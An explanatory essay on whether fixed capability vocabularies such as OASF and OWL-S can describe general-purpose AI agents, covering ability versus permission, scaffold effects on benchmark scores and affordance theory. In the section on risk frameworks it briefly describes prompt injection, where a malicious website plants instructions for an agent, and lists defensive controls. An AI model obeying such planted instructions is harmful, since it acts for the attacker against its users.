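# Whether fixed ontologies can describe what general-purpose AI agents are able to do

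## What a capability vocabulary is and what it is used for

A capability vocabulary is a list of labels for describing what software can do. Developers attach these labels to AI agents, which are programs in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions. Other people and programs use the labels to find an agent, decide what access to give it, or report how it did in a test. The list usually predates the agent. This causes little trouble for a program with a handful of functions, but researchers and engineers disagree about whether such a list can work for a general-purpose agent, which takes on tasks that nobody named in advance.

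### An agent record

AGNTCY's *Creating an Agent Record*, a guide from an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, contains a sample entry for an agent called the Tourist Scheduling Coordinator. The entry follows the Open Agentic Schema Framework (OASF), the project's format for describing agents. A line of ordinary text explains that the agent matches tourists with tour guides. The following labels are there for machines:

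| Part of the record | Label | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | hospitality_and_tourism/tourism_management | 1505 |
| Skill | agent_orchestration/task_decomposition | 1001 |
| Skill | agent_orchestration/multi_agent_planning | 1003 |
| Skill | agent_orchestration/agent_coordination | 1004 |

A skill label names a kind of ability, and a domain label names a field of work. The developer picks both from OASF's catalogues. Each label is a path from the general to the specific, paired with a number. In an early version of the skill list, AGNTCY's *Taxonomy of AI Agent Skills*, the numbers follow the same hierarchy. Natural language generation is 102, and text summarization, one level below it, is 10202.

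Labels arranged in this way form a taxonomy, which is the simplest kind of ontology. An ontology explicitly specifies the kinds of things in a subject area and how they relate, in a form machines can use. OASF as a whole is a richer ontology than its tree of skills because it also specifies what a record is, which parts it has and which attributes each part must have.

The skill list is also a fixed vocabulary, in that its maintainers set the labels before anyone describes an agent with them and change them only by issuing a new version. To add a skill, a contributor finds a place for it in the tree, writes a definition file, gives the skill a unique identifier and submits the change to the project, according to AGNTCY's *OASF Contribution Guide*. AGNTCY's *Records and Validation* explains that a directory's server rejects any record containing a label that is not in the schema the directory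 uses. Labels do change between versions, and AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework* names skills as an area where the project expects to expand, but a developer describing an agent can use only the labels in the current list.

In a second sample record, AGNTCY describes an email agent from Cisco as one that "can send and receive emails", but gives it three skill labels: search, summarization and document retrieval. None of them covers sending, so a program that compares only skill labels would miss the main function that a person would learn from the description. This example comes from documentation, so it is weak evidence about how carefully developers label real agents. Still, the server checks whether each skill label exists in the schema, and that check would not catch the omission.

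### Two meanings of "capability"

An agent needs access to a mail account as well as skill to send email, and a skill label does not provide that access. The word "capability" is used for both ability and authority. Ability is what an agent would reliably succeed at if it tried, in stated conditions. Authority is what the people in charge of an agent permit and technically enable it to do to files, networks, accounts and other resources.

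The authority sense comes from computer security. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces it to Dennis and Van Horn, who used "capability" to mean an unforgeable token that grants its bearer specific permissions. Writers on agents still use the word this way. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a capability specify the resource, the allowed operation, any bounds on values, an expiry, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it requires. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes a list of "capabilities" for agents, such as internet access, adapted from Android permissions.

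Suppose an office gives an agent write access to a folder of quarterly reports until Friday. An administrator can specify this authority completely by naming the folder, the operation and the end date. The computer enforces the grant regardless of how well the agent writes reports. A poor agent with access can fill the folder with errors or overwrite good files, while an excellent agent without it can write an accurate report but have nowhere to save it. So neither authority nor ability can be inferred from the other. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for autonomous robots, notes that being able to administer medication does not authorize a system to do so in a clinic.

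Even ability and access together may not determine what an agent should do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owners tested and approved under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption then makes those assumptions false. The agent's model, tools and credentials have not changed, but the evidence that justified letting it trade on its own no longer applies.

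Using "capability" for different kinds of things has caused practical problems. Apache Magpie, a software project that maintains workflows for agents, had used one list of nine capabilities for both its workflows and its tools, according to its proposal *RFC-AI-0005*. The labels named phases of work, such as triage or review. They suited workflows, but 24 of the 33 tools ended up under the catch-all label "setup", and four labels had no tools. The proposal splits the list in two, one for what a workflow does and one for the interface a tool provides. This split differs from the one between ability and authority, but the mistake is similar because the maintainers had used one set of labels to answer two questions.

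### What it takes to have an ability

An administrator can look up an agent's authority in a configuration file but not its abilities, and it is less obvious what having an ability means. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a conditional analysis: roughly, a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition for testing.

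In the full version, the evaluator first decides what will count as doing X by choosing a range of test cases, which Harding and Sharadin call queries, and a condition for success on each. The model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across the queries: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at X, the model succeeds at X.

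The word "tried" is shorthand for the if-clause, and it does not commit anyone to the view that models have intentions. Harding and Sharadin give a behavioural test for it. An output directed at X should change when the input changes in a way that matters for X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant to X. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question is, its answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but it remains 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model was not adding.

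The clause is meant to exclude success by coincidence. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised these particular vases, or is sorting them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as word overlap. Its performance fell on examples that researchers had built to defeat those rules.

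"Reliably" means across a range of suitable queries. A program that emits random text will eventually produce any correct answer, but this doesn't show that it has the ability. The success rate required depends on the ability. For something harmful, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be cause for concern.

Background conditions are the circumstances of the test. For Kevin, they include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vases. For a language model, they include the prompt, the method of sampling outputs and any filters or other software around the model. The definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so it describes a generic ability, which a model can have without ever displaying it. Harding and Sharadin contrast this with a deployment-specific ability, which the evaluator tests under whatever conditions the deployment holds fixed. If a perfect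 content filter blocks every harmful output of some kind, the model still has the generic ability to produce such outputs, but the product made of model and filter lacks the deployment-specific one. A person choosing an agent for a job mostly wants to know about deployment-specific abilities. A safety evaluator may care more about generic ones, since somebody could remove the filter.

The analysis has gaps when applied to agents. The perturbation test works poorly for tasks such as translation, where nearly any change to the input matters. Harding and Sharadin also developed the analysis for text-only language models and left systems that contain such models to future work. They suggest treating a model and the software around it as a new model when that software becomes complex enough. This seems right for agents, and it implies that an ability label belongs to the combination, not to the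 model inside it.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives a rival definition of a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks, given how difficult each task is. Under this definition an agent has some level of an ability, whereas under the conditional analysis it either has the ability or lacks it, relative to a threshold. Each skill entry in the two sample OASF records consists of a name and a number. It omits the conditions, as well as the threshold or level that the chosen definition requires.

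### Why a general-purpose agent is harder to describe

A flight-booking service searches for flights, holds seats, takes payment and cancels bookings. Its developers wrote those functions one by one, so they can list them, and the list stays correct until the next release. Shajari contrasts conventional applications, which run a relatively stable set of operations, with agents, which select among actions, make intermediate plans and adapt as they go. An agent may also change when someone updates its model, prompt, tools or memory. A general-purpose agent with a web browser and a payment card may well be able to book a flight, but the same model without them can only give advice about flights.

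A scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that make a model into an agent. The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair 500 real software problems. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine, the gap was 29.8 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger gap from another leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

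These comparisons use submissions from different teams, with different amounts of engineering behind each entry, so they do not isolate the effect of the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) made a more controlled comparison and found a much smaller effect. It ran three recent open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. There can still be noticeable gaps when the share of variance is small. One of the models, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two. The most likely explanation is that recent models depend less on the details of a competent scaffold than older ones did, although the comparison covered only three models and only coding tasks.

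An average score can also hide the effect of a scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks together and found that scaffold choice can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. Two versions of an agent could therefore earn the same label, such as "software engineering", while solving different problems.

Some models' capabilities also depend on how much reasoning they are allowed. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied this limit for two models on 161 general tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points between the low and high settings, while GPT-5.4's scores stayed within 3.7 points of each other across all settings. A capability label may therefore be true of an agent at one setting and false at another, and no general correction would fix this because the size of the effect differs so much between models.

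### Three uses, and what a wrong label costs

Whether these problems matter depends on what the labels are for. People use them to find an agent for a task, to decide what an agent is allowed to do, and to state what an evaluation has shown.

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) gives the example of a search for agents that can summarize regulated clinical material and return the result in a particular data format. If a label overstates what an agent can do, the task goes to an agent that fails at it, and the requester loses some time and money before trying another. If a label is missing, the search misses a suitable agent, and probably nobody finds out. Both errors usually do little harm as long as someone checks the work, which is important with clinical summaries.

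Too broad a permission is more dangerous than too narrow a one, because it lets an agent delete files, spend money or disclose data, perhaps before anyone can step in. Too narrow a permission stops the work, and the user notices. *ARC* argues that the evidence required for authorization should rise with a system's autonomy, because a more autonomous system can do harm for longer unobserved. An approval can also become outdated before it is used. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading order receives approval and waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit shrinks. A program that relies on the earlier approval will still execute the order.

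An evaluation claim is used more widely than the other two kinds of label, since buyers and regulators may rely on it without repeating the test. Hardy and colleagues show how easily such a claim can go beyond the evidence. They estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a high value means that a ranking reflects lasting differences between the things it ranks. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (model and scaffold together) and 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. The same results can therefore be good evidence that one system beats another but poor evidence that its underlying model is better, so a customer who buys the model to run in a different scaffold may not get the performance they expected. In safety work, the worst error is to report that an ability is absent when the testers merely failed to bring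 it out.

A label can be good enough for one of these uses and useless for another. "Email" may be enough to shortlist agents, but it does not specify whether an agent may send messages or only draft them. Apache Magpie's revised list separates the two. Its label for outgoing mail covers drafting, and sending is a separate step that a human approves.

### Four positions

Supporters of a shared fixed vocabulary argue that agents from different developers can find and work with one another only if everyone describes them in the same terms. Critics reply that nobody can list a general-purpose agent's abilities in advance, because those abilities depend on the situation and on uses no one has thought of yet. Others would drop the list and let developers describe agents in ordinary language, with search software or a language model matching descriptions to tasks. Still others would fix the vocabulary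 for permissions but not for abilities, arguing that the resources an agent can access are far easier to list than the things it might do with them.

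## The case for a shared fixed vocabulary

Much of the software that makes decisions about agents belongs to someone other than the agent's developer. A router at one company sends a task to another company's agent, a policy engine decides whether to allow an action, and an auditor checks months later whether the action followed the rules. Supporters of a shared vocabulary argue that these parties need labels that mean the same thing to all of them, and that ordinary prose cannot provide such labels.

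### The trouble with prose

*Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces* (Pelov, 2026) makes the argument about tools, the functions and services that an agent calls. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Under MCP, each tool has a name, a prose description and a schema that specifies the form of its input. The schema can be so loose that it allows almost any input.

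A company might forbid its agents to pay more than €500 without approval. If the payment tool's schema requires an amount and a currency, a policy engine can enforce the rule with a simple comparison. If the tool accepts an instruction such as "settle the usual invoice", a language model has to interpret the call, and two policy engines may give different results for the same call. Searching for a tool by its description has the same problem, with the added risk that a developer writes the description to manipulate the model that reads it. An auditor with only prose logs can only reinterpret them, because they can't be checked mechanically.

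A developer may also change a tool's description after a reviewer has approved it. MCP does not attach a version number to these descriptions, so a policy engine cannot confirm that the tool an agent calls still has the interface the reviewer saw.

Pelov asks whether developers should be able to declare a tool "bounded", meaning that schemas fully describe its inputs, outputs and errors, so software can check every call and result without interpreting them. The tool's effects need not be predictable. For example, a seat-booking tool could be bounded even though nobody knows in advance whether a seat will be free. The draft deliberately proposes no mechanism, although Pelov reports having built a prototype.

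The argument applies only partly to agents' abilities. Pelov exempts open-ended tools, such as question answering and text generation, because prose and interpretation are essential to them. A general-purpose agent takes requests in ordinary language, so it too is open-ended. The draft therefore supports fixed descriptions of the tools an agent calls much better than it supports fixed descriptions of what the agent can do with them.

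Polleres, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services*, make a similar complaint about descriptions of agents themselves. Under Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills, largely in prose. Polleres and colleagues call such descriptions "prone to ambiguity" because natural language alone does not capture precisely what a service does. They add that when several tools look similar, it is hard to tell why a model chose one of them.

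Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, quote this argument and give an example of what a formal description could add. An assistant has to list researchers who have never been invited speakers at a major conference. If it finds no invitation for a researcher in a database, there may have been none, or nobody may have recorded it. If the publisher has declared, in a form software can process, that the list of invited speakers is complete for those conferences, the assistant can treat the missing entry as a "no". A sentence of prose could convey the same thing, but the assistant would have to find it and interpret it correctly. The publisher's statement could be wrong in either form.

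A common format does not help much if everyone fills it with different words. Ioannides, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Mod-X*, call this "semantic fragmentation". In their example, a European hotel agent offers Standard, Superior and Deluxe rooms, while an American travel agent expects Economy, Business and Premium. They propose a system that would translate between such terms using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and links to an ontology, but they have not built all of it. Because the system relies partly on automatic translation, the proposal is better evidence that the problem exists than that a single vocabulary would solve it.

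### How OWL-S and WSMO described services

In the early 2000s, researchers built a far more ambitious shared vocabulary so that software agents could find and combine web services by themselves. The two main frameworks were OWL-S, based on the Web Ontology Language, and WSMO, the Web Service Modeling Ontology. Both describe a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* (Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues, 2002) illustrates these with a service that sells books. Its inputs are the book's title and author, its output is an order confirmation, and its precondition is a valid credit card. Its effects are a charge to the card and a change in who owns the book.

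Payne and colleagues explain that an OWL-S description consists of a profile of what the service does, a process model of how it works, and a grounding that specifies how to call it. WSMO put more emphasis on mediators, components that resolve mismatches between ontologies or between a user's goal and a service.

Paolucci and colleagues used DAML-S, the predecessor of OWL-S, to match requests with advertisements. A request describes an imaginary service that would meet the requester's need, and a program compares it with each advertisement using a hierarchy of concepts. In their example, vehicles divide into cars and buses, and cars divide into sedans, station wagons and SUVs. The requester wants a service that takes a price and returns a sedan. The program looks for an advertised output to match each requested output, and grades the match by where the two concepts lie in the hierarchy:

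| Requested output | Advertised output | Relation in the hierarchy | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | Sedan | Same concept | Exact |
| Sedan | Car | Sedan is directly below car | Exact |
| Sedan | Vehicle | Sedan is two levels below vehicle | Plug-in |
| Car | Sedan | Advertised concept is narrower than the request | Subsumes |
| Sedan | Bus | Neither concept includes the other | Fail |

Paolucci and colleagues count an advertisement for cars as an exact match for a request for sedans because they assume that a provider who advertises cars commits to offering every type directly below "car" in the hierarchy. A provider with only station wagons should advertise station wagons. An advertisement for vehicles is a weaker, "plug-in" match for the same request, because a seller of vehicles probably has some type of car but may not have sedans. In a "subsumes" match, the provider meets only part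 of the request, as when someone asks for cars in general and the seller has only sedans.

If a request has several outputs, the program grades an advertisement by its worst match among them and rejects it if any output fails to match. The program then compares inputs in the opposite direction, because the requester must supply everything the service needs. In the example, both sides list a price, which is an exact match. The program ranks advertisements by their outputs and uses inputs only to break ties. A requester can also set a minimum grade.

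Anyone with the hierarchy can check how the program reached a grade, which is an advantage over a language model's unexplained choice. But the grade depends on how the hierarchy is arranged. One user of the method had placed "digital camera" and "digital camera with flash" side by side under "camera", so a request for a camera with flash did not match a seller of digital cameras. Paolucci (2004), in the mailing-list message *Re: Matchmaking and subsume/plugin filters*, replied that cameras with flash belonged under digital cameras. With that correction, the pair is an exact match under the 2002 rules, even though the seller may have no camera with a flash.

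The program also ignores preconditions and effects, so it cannot distinguish a service that sells a car at a given price from one that only reports which cars cost that much. Evan Wallace, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked Paolucci whether to reduce the method's false positives with a more detailed ontology or with an accepted language for preconditions and effects.

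Paolucci and colleagues foresaw that some providers would advertise too broadly, even as "a provider of everything", to appear in more searches. Their ranking discourages this by usually grading a very general advertisement lower than a specific one. This works badly for general-purpose agents, because an agent that honestly advertises a very broad service would rank below a specialist that does the task worse.

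### Why semantic web services saw little use

Work on OWL-S and WSMO stopped around 2008, according to Polleres and colleagues, and the software for running WSMO never got far beyond prototypes. For *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing searched the public web and an archive of scientific papers for semantic service descriptions in 2007 and early 2008. They found 1,439, but all except about 65 were in collections that researchers had made to test search programs. Companies may have kept others on internal systems that the search could not reach, but Klusch and Zhing had no evidence either way.

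Polleres and colleagues blame the low uptake partly on the effort of writing formal descriptions. With few descriptions available, registries and matching programs had little to work with, so providers had little reason to write more. In slides for the same talk, they add that complex logical reasoning did not scale as a way of finding services. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) also mentions the burden of maintaining ontologies and poor compatibility with modern programming interfaces. Older standards for communication between agents, from the standards body FIPA, also stalled on the open web. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) attributes this to their complexity and poor fit with how web services exchange messages.

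These explanations were made after the fact, and it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. The history of UDDI, a simpler registry standard, suggests that formal logic was not the only obstacle. UDDI let providers classify their services with ordinary business categories, which was much less demanding than describing them in OWL-S. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public UDDI registries, but Polleres and colleagues report that all of them seem to have closed before 2010. So simplicity alone does not guarantee that a modern taxonomy will be adopted.

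Some later matching programs relied less on logic. Klusch, Fries and Sycara found in *OWLS-MX* that results improved significantly when their program used text similarity where logical matching failed.

Language models can match services using a few examples in prose, as Polleres and colleagues point out, so automation no longer requires formal descriptions. The models could presumably also draft these descriptions, which would remove much of the labour that held back OWL-S. But providers would still have to agree on the concepts, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

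### How OASF works and grows

The skill labels in OASF, the format behind AGNTCY's agent records, are much simpler than an OWL-S profile because they omit inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. InfoSleuth, a system from the 1990s, took a similar approach by assigning one concept to each type of service. Paolucci and colleagues contrasted their own method with it. Dogac, Laleci and colleagues argued in *Exploiting Web Service Semantics* that registries based on taxonomies do not support automatic discovery, negotiation and composition of services. OASF's skill labels are open to the same objection, but developers can use them without writing the formal descriptions that proved so burdensome.

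Besides skills and domains, OASF has modules, which add structured information to a record. In *Support Anthropic Agent Skills Standard in OASF*, muscariello proposes a module that would let records describe skill packages, which are folders of instructions and code that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Contributors can add a category at any level of the hierarchy. OASF takes much of its design from the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, as AGNTCY acknowledges, and its server derives from that project's software.

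A schema server checks whether a record conforms to a particular version of OASF. According to AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework Server*, one release can support several versions, including 0.8.0, 1.0.0 and 1.1.0, but current releases no longer support 0.7.0. A developer who described an agent under 0.7.0 therefore has to update the record before a current release can validate it.

A contributor who proposes a new skill first tests it on a local server. AGNTCY aims to review submissions within 10 days and closes any that have been inactive for 60 days. The maintainers try to limit changes that would break existing records to major releases.

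An organisation that needs its own labels can write an extension with new skills, domains and modules, and run a server that validates records against it. To make the extension public, it reserves a name and number in a shared registry so that its labels do not clash with anyone else's. But a directory rejects labels that are missing from its schema, so the new labels work only with parties that have adopted the extension.

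### Linking labels to risks and controls

A fixed list can also help an organisation decide which safeguards an agent needs. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, designed for organisations that run too many agents to assess each from scratch. It has 13 capability labels in three groups. The cognitive group includes planning and delegation to other agents, the interaction group includes internet search and business transactions, and the operational group includes running code and managing files.

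Khoo and colleagues label actions instead of tools because many tools allow the same action and one tool can allow many actions. Several products search the web, for example, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent both read and change code. They define a capability as what a system can do on its own with the tools and resources it can access, so the labels combine ability with authority. "Official Communication", for instance, applies to an agent that can write and publish statements on an organisation's behalf without human oversight.

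Under one recommended process, a developer declares which labels apply to an agent and a central team checks the declaration. Each label is linked to a list of known risks. The developer scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, sets aside those below the organisation's thresholds, and applies or adapts the recommended controls for the rest. For example, the label "Internet & Search Access" is linked to the risk of prompt injection, in which a malicious website contains instructions to the agent. The controls for this risk include filtering web content before it enters the prompt and retrieving results through a structured interface instead of scraping pages.

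Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. A research agent has three of the labels, which, together with its components and design, give 38 risks to assess. Ten of these pass the thresholds and call for 17 controls. A coding agent with seven labels starts with 48 risks, of which 25 remain, partly because its organisation has chosen a stricter threshold. The examples show that the process is workable on paper, but Khoo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the risks and controls are the right ones.

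The labels are coarse. "Code Execution" covers both an agent that tidies spreadsheets and one that finds exploitable flaws in software. This is tolerable in a checklist because a label only has to prompt reviewers to ask the right questions, and an unnecessary label only adds some review time. A missing label is worse because nobody asks the questions. Khoo and colleagues also warn that some risks arise from combinations of capabilities, which a review that takes the labels one at a time could overlook.

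### Does the list have to be complete?

Supporters can argue that a fixed vocabulary is useful even if, as critics object, no list can cover everything a general-purpose agent is able to do. A directory that reliably finds agents for translation and summarization is worth having even if it has no label for writing crosswords. Payne and colleagues, who favour formal descriptions, write that a universal ontology of tasks would be "neither realistic nor necessary". They propose a separate catalogue for each application, drawn from ontologies that fields such as medicine already use. Pelov likewise wants bounded tools to exist alongside open-ended ones. Maintainers can also add missing entries. AGNTCY expects its list of skills to grow, and Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to review their list of risks regularly.

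This reply is convincing for search and checklists, where a partial list still saves people work. It is much less useful for safety claims, because anyone who makes it concedes that a missing label is not evidence of a missing ability. If an agent's record contains no label for biology, a regulator learns nothing about whether the agent could help someone design a pathogen.

Even on this view, the vocabulary will lag behind the agents, because someone has to notice a new ability, define it and get the definition into a release. Until then, developers have to use the nearest existing label or leave the ability out, and some have already complained that OASF's skill list is too restrictive. A private extension is quicker, but its labels mean nothing to parties that haven't adopted it, so it doesn't provide the common meaning the vocabulary was created for. Prose has to cover whatever the labels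 omit, so routers and policy engines will still need a language model to interpret some descriptions.

Adding labels is therefore a good way to fix an incomplete vocabulary only if new abilities appear slowly enough for maintainers to keep up and the existing labels keep their meaning as the list grows.

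## The case that abilities cannot be listed in advance

Some critics think maintainers could never finish such a list, however fast they worked. Their most detailed argument comes from theoretical biology. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli hold that nobody can say in advance everything people could do with a screwdriver. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) apply the argument mainly to evolution, in which organisms keep finding new uses for the parts they already have, but they say it also covers technology. General-purpose AI agents look like a clear case, since people give them tasks their developers never planned for.

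### The argument, with an engine block as the example

Kauffman and Roli start from affordances, the uses that a particular agent can make of something in a particular setting. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term for what an environment offers an animal. Kauffman and Roli's main example is an engine block, which can power a car, serve as both engine and chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinder bores, or crack coconuts on a corner.

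The first premise of this case is that an object's uses depend on the agent's goals and setting as well as on the object. The corner of an engine block is useful for cracking coconuts only to someone who has a coconut and wants to open it. An engineer could measure every part of the block and still not think of this use.

The second premise is that new uses keep arising and have no name until someone finds them. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. Kauffman and Roli give a similar example from biology. Water got into the lung of an ancient fish, and the mixture of air and water happened to help it sense its buoyancy. The lung evolved into the swim bladder, an organ with a function that had not existed before.

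The third premise is that no rule lets us derive one use of an object from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight cannot deduce that it can also crack coconuts, because a paperweight only has to be heavy, while cracking a coconut takes hard corners. The uses also have no natural order in which one leads to the next.

Kauffman and Roli conclude that the number of uses is "indefinite", meaning that it is not a particular number, such as 17, and nobody could show that it is infinite.

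Kauffman and Roli then argue that set theory does not apply to uses. Under its axiom of extensionality, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. If nobody can definitively settle what the uses of a screwdriver are, nobody can prove that they are the same as the uses of an engine block, so Kauffman and Roli infer that the axiom fails. They add that the axiom of choice also fails, because it implies that the members of any set can be put in order, and uses have no order. Since most of mathematics rests on set theory, they conclude that no model based on sets can describe how new uses emerge.

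*The world is not a theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021), a preprint of the article posted ten months earlier, had drawn the stronger conclusion that a mathematical theory of affordances is impossible. The published version rules out only models based on set theory that describe how uses emerge over time. It accepts that scientists can model the organisms that exist at a given moment, and it leaves open whether someone might invent a new kind of mathematics to model how uses emerge.

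### Problems with the step to set theory

Even the published conclusion goes further than the premises support. Under extensionality, two sets are the same if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can list those members or prove that they match. Mathematicians routinely work with sets whose members no procedure can fully identify, such as the set of computer programs that eventually stop running.

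Uses can also be listed without a natural order, because an arbitrary one will do. The axiom of choice guarantees only that some ordering exists. The five uses of the engine block, for example, could be listed alphabetically.

Kauffman and Roli also argue that numbers cannot be constructed from uses, because zero would have to correspond to the set of objects with exactly zero uses, and no such objects exist. But that set is therefore empty, and the empty set is what the construction needs.

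They have a better defence, which is that the future uses of an object are unsettled, not merely unknown. They compare uses to real numbers in intuitionistic mathematics, where a real number is a process that develops over time. But ordinary sets can express this too. Let U(t) be the set of uses that people have found for engine blocks by year t. Each U(t) is finite, and the set grows as people find more uses. Nobody has a rule for working out next year's set from this year's. That is a real limit on prediction, but it follows from the second and third premises without any claim about set theory.

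### Combining words and using broad labels

A fixed vocabulary can describe more things than it has single words for, if it has rules for combining those words. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number. Likewise, a language with words for objects, materials and actions can describe cracking a coconut on an engine block before anyone has tried it.

Kauffman and Roli reply that the symbols for future uses do not exist yet, whereas the digits of a real number come from a known alphabet. But people will presumably spell the names of new uses with known letters too. Kauffman and Roli's own article mentions Jorge Luis Borges's fictional Library of Babel, which holds every possible 410-page book and therefore a description of every future use that fits into 410 pages. They mention the library to make a different point, that only a reader can distinguish a meaningful book from a random string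 of letters, and they are right. A grammar that can describe every use can also describe uses that don't work, such as cracking coconuts with soup, and it provides no way to find out which descriptions are true.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) compares a computer program to a box of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but their shapes determine all of them. If someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, the bricks can take any shape and join at any point, so nobody can list the components any more.

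Roli and colleagues also concede that a program could deduce that an engine block can be used to crack open a coconut if it had three pieces of information: that engine blocks have rigid, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable thing against such a corner can break it, and that coconuts are breakable. So even if no rule leads from one use to another, a rule can lead from an object's properties to many of its uses. Whether uses can be listed in advance then depends largely on whether someone can list the relevant properties. Roli and colleagues think this is impossible, because a complex object always has some properties that nobody has noticed.

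Most skill lists for AI agents have no rules for combining skills. An OASF record can include labels for both task decomposition and text summarization without specifying whether the agent can break a large summarizing job into parts. OWL-S descriptions could express much more, but they required far more work.

Broad labels are an easier way to cover abilities that nobody has foreseen. "Holds things down" covers setting an engine block on a stack of papers and any similar use someone thinks of later. "Edits files" will still describe an agent when people invent new kinds of documents. A list can even be made complete by including "does something", but that label is useless for choosing between agents. "Edits files" covers both correcting a laboratory record and falsifying one, and a person deciding whether to trust the agent needs to tell these apart.

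### A logic of affordances

A mathematical theory of affordances based on sets already exists. *Towards a Logic of Affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, each described by a row in a table of attributes. In the paper's example, the actors are people with a height and a level of agility, the objects are balls with a diameter and a weight, and the environments are playgrounds that may or may not be suitable for basketball. The affordance of dunking a ball is then the set of all triples of person, ball and playground for which a dunk is possible.

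Two of the people in the table are both 181 cm tall and have professional agility, but only one of them can dunk. Gruszczyński and colleagues suggest that the other may have a knee injury, which the table has no column for. To deal with such cases they use rough sets, a method for reasoning about things that the available attributes cannot tell apart. They group together all actors with identical rows, and do the same for objects and environments. Write [a], [o] and [e] for the groups that contain a particular actor, object and environment, and φ for the affordance. There are three possibilities:

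| Condition | Meaning | Status of the triple |
|---|---|---|
| [a] × [o] × [e] lies wholly inside φ | Every combination with the same description allows the action | Certain |
| [a] × [o] × [e] lies partly inside φ | Some combinations with the same description allow it | Possible |
| [a] × [o] × [e] lies wholly outside φ | No combination with the same description allows it | Ruled out |

Under this description, both 181 cm players are "possible" dunkers. It is too coarse to separate the one who can certainly dunk from the one who cannot.

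The same scheme could apply to a directory of agents. A search can reasonably return every agent in the "certain" and "possible" rows and let the requester try them. A buyer who needs a guarantee should accept only agents in the "certain" row, and a single failure by one agent removes every agent with the same description from that row. To show that an agent lacks a dangerous ability, the directory must place it in the "ruled out" row, which requires evidence about every agent that shares its description.

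This theory counts against the preprint's claim that affordances cannot be treated mathematically. It does not contradict the published version, because the theory describes a fixed set of actors, objects and environments at one moment, and the modeller has to name the affordance first. A new use may also require a new column. A column for knee injuries would separate the two players, but the modeller would probably think of adding it only after seeing a player fail.

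### Replies on phase spaces and new terms

Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that a detailed enough description of the universe would already include every possible use of an object. Physicists describe a system by its phase space, which is the set of all states it could be in. For balls on a billiard table, the edges of the table fix the possible positions, and the laws of motion determine how the balls move. On this view, every use of an engine block, including those not yet found, may be a path through some enormous phase space.

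In the preprint, Kauffman and Roli reply that a modeller constructs a phase space by choosing which variables matter, based on what people have observed so far, and that later developments can make other variables relevant. The published reply relies more on the direction of explanation. In particle physics, small parts explain the behaviour of the whole, but hearts exist because pumping blood kept whole organisms alive, so a description of particles would not identify pumping as the function that mattered. Kauffman and Roli accept that biologists can explain the heart now that it exists. They reject the suggestion that a model could be approximately right, because a forecaster who does not know the possible outcomes cannot assign probabilities to them, and so cannot estimate how wrong the forecast is likely to be.

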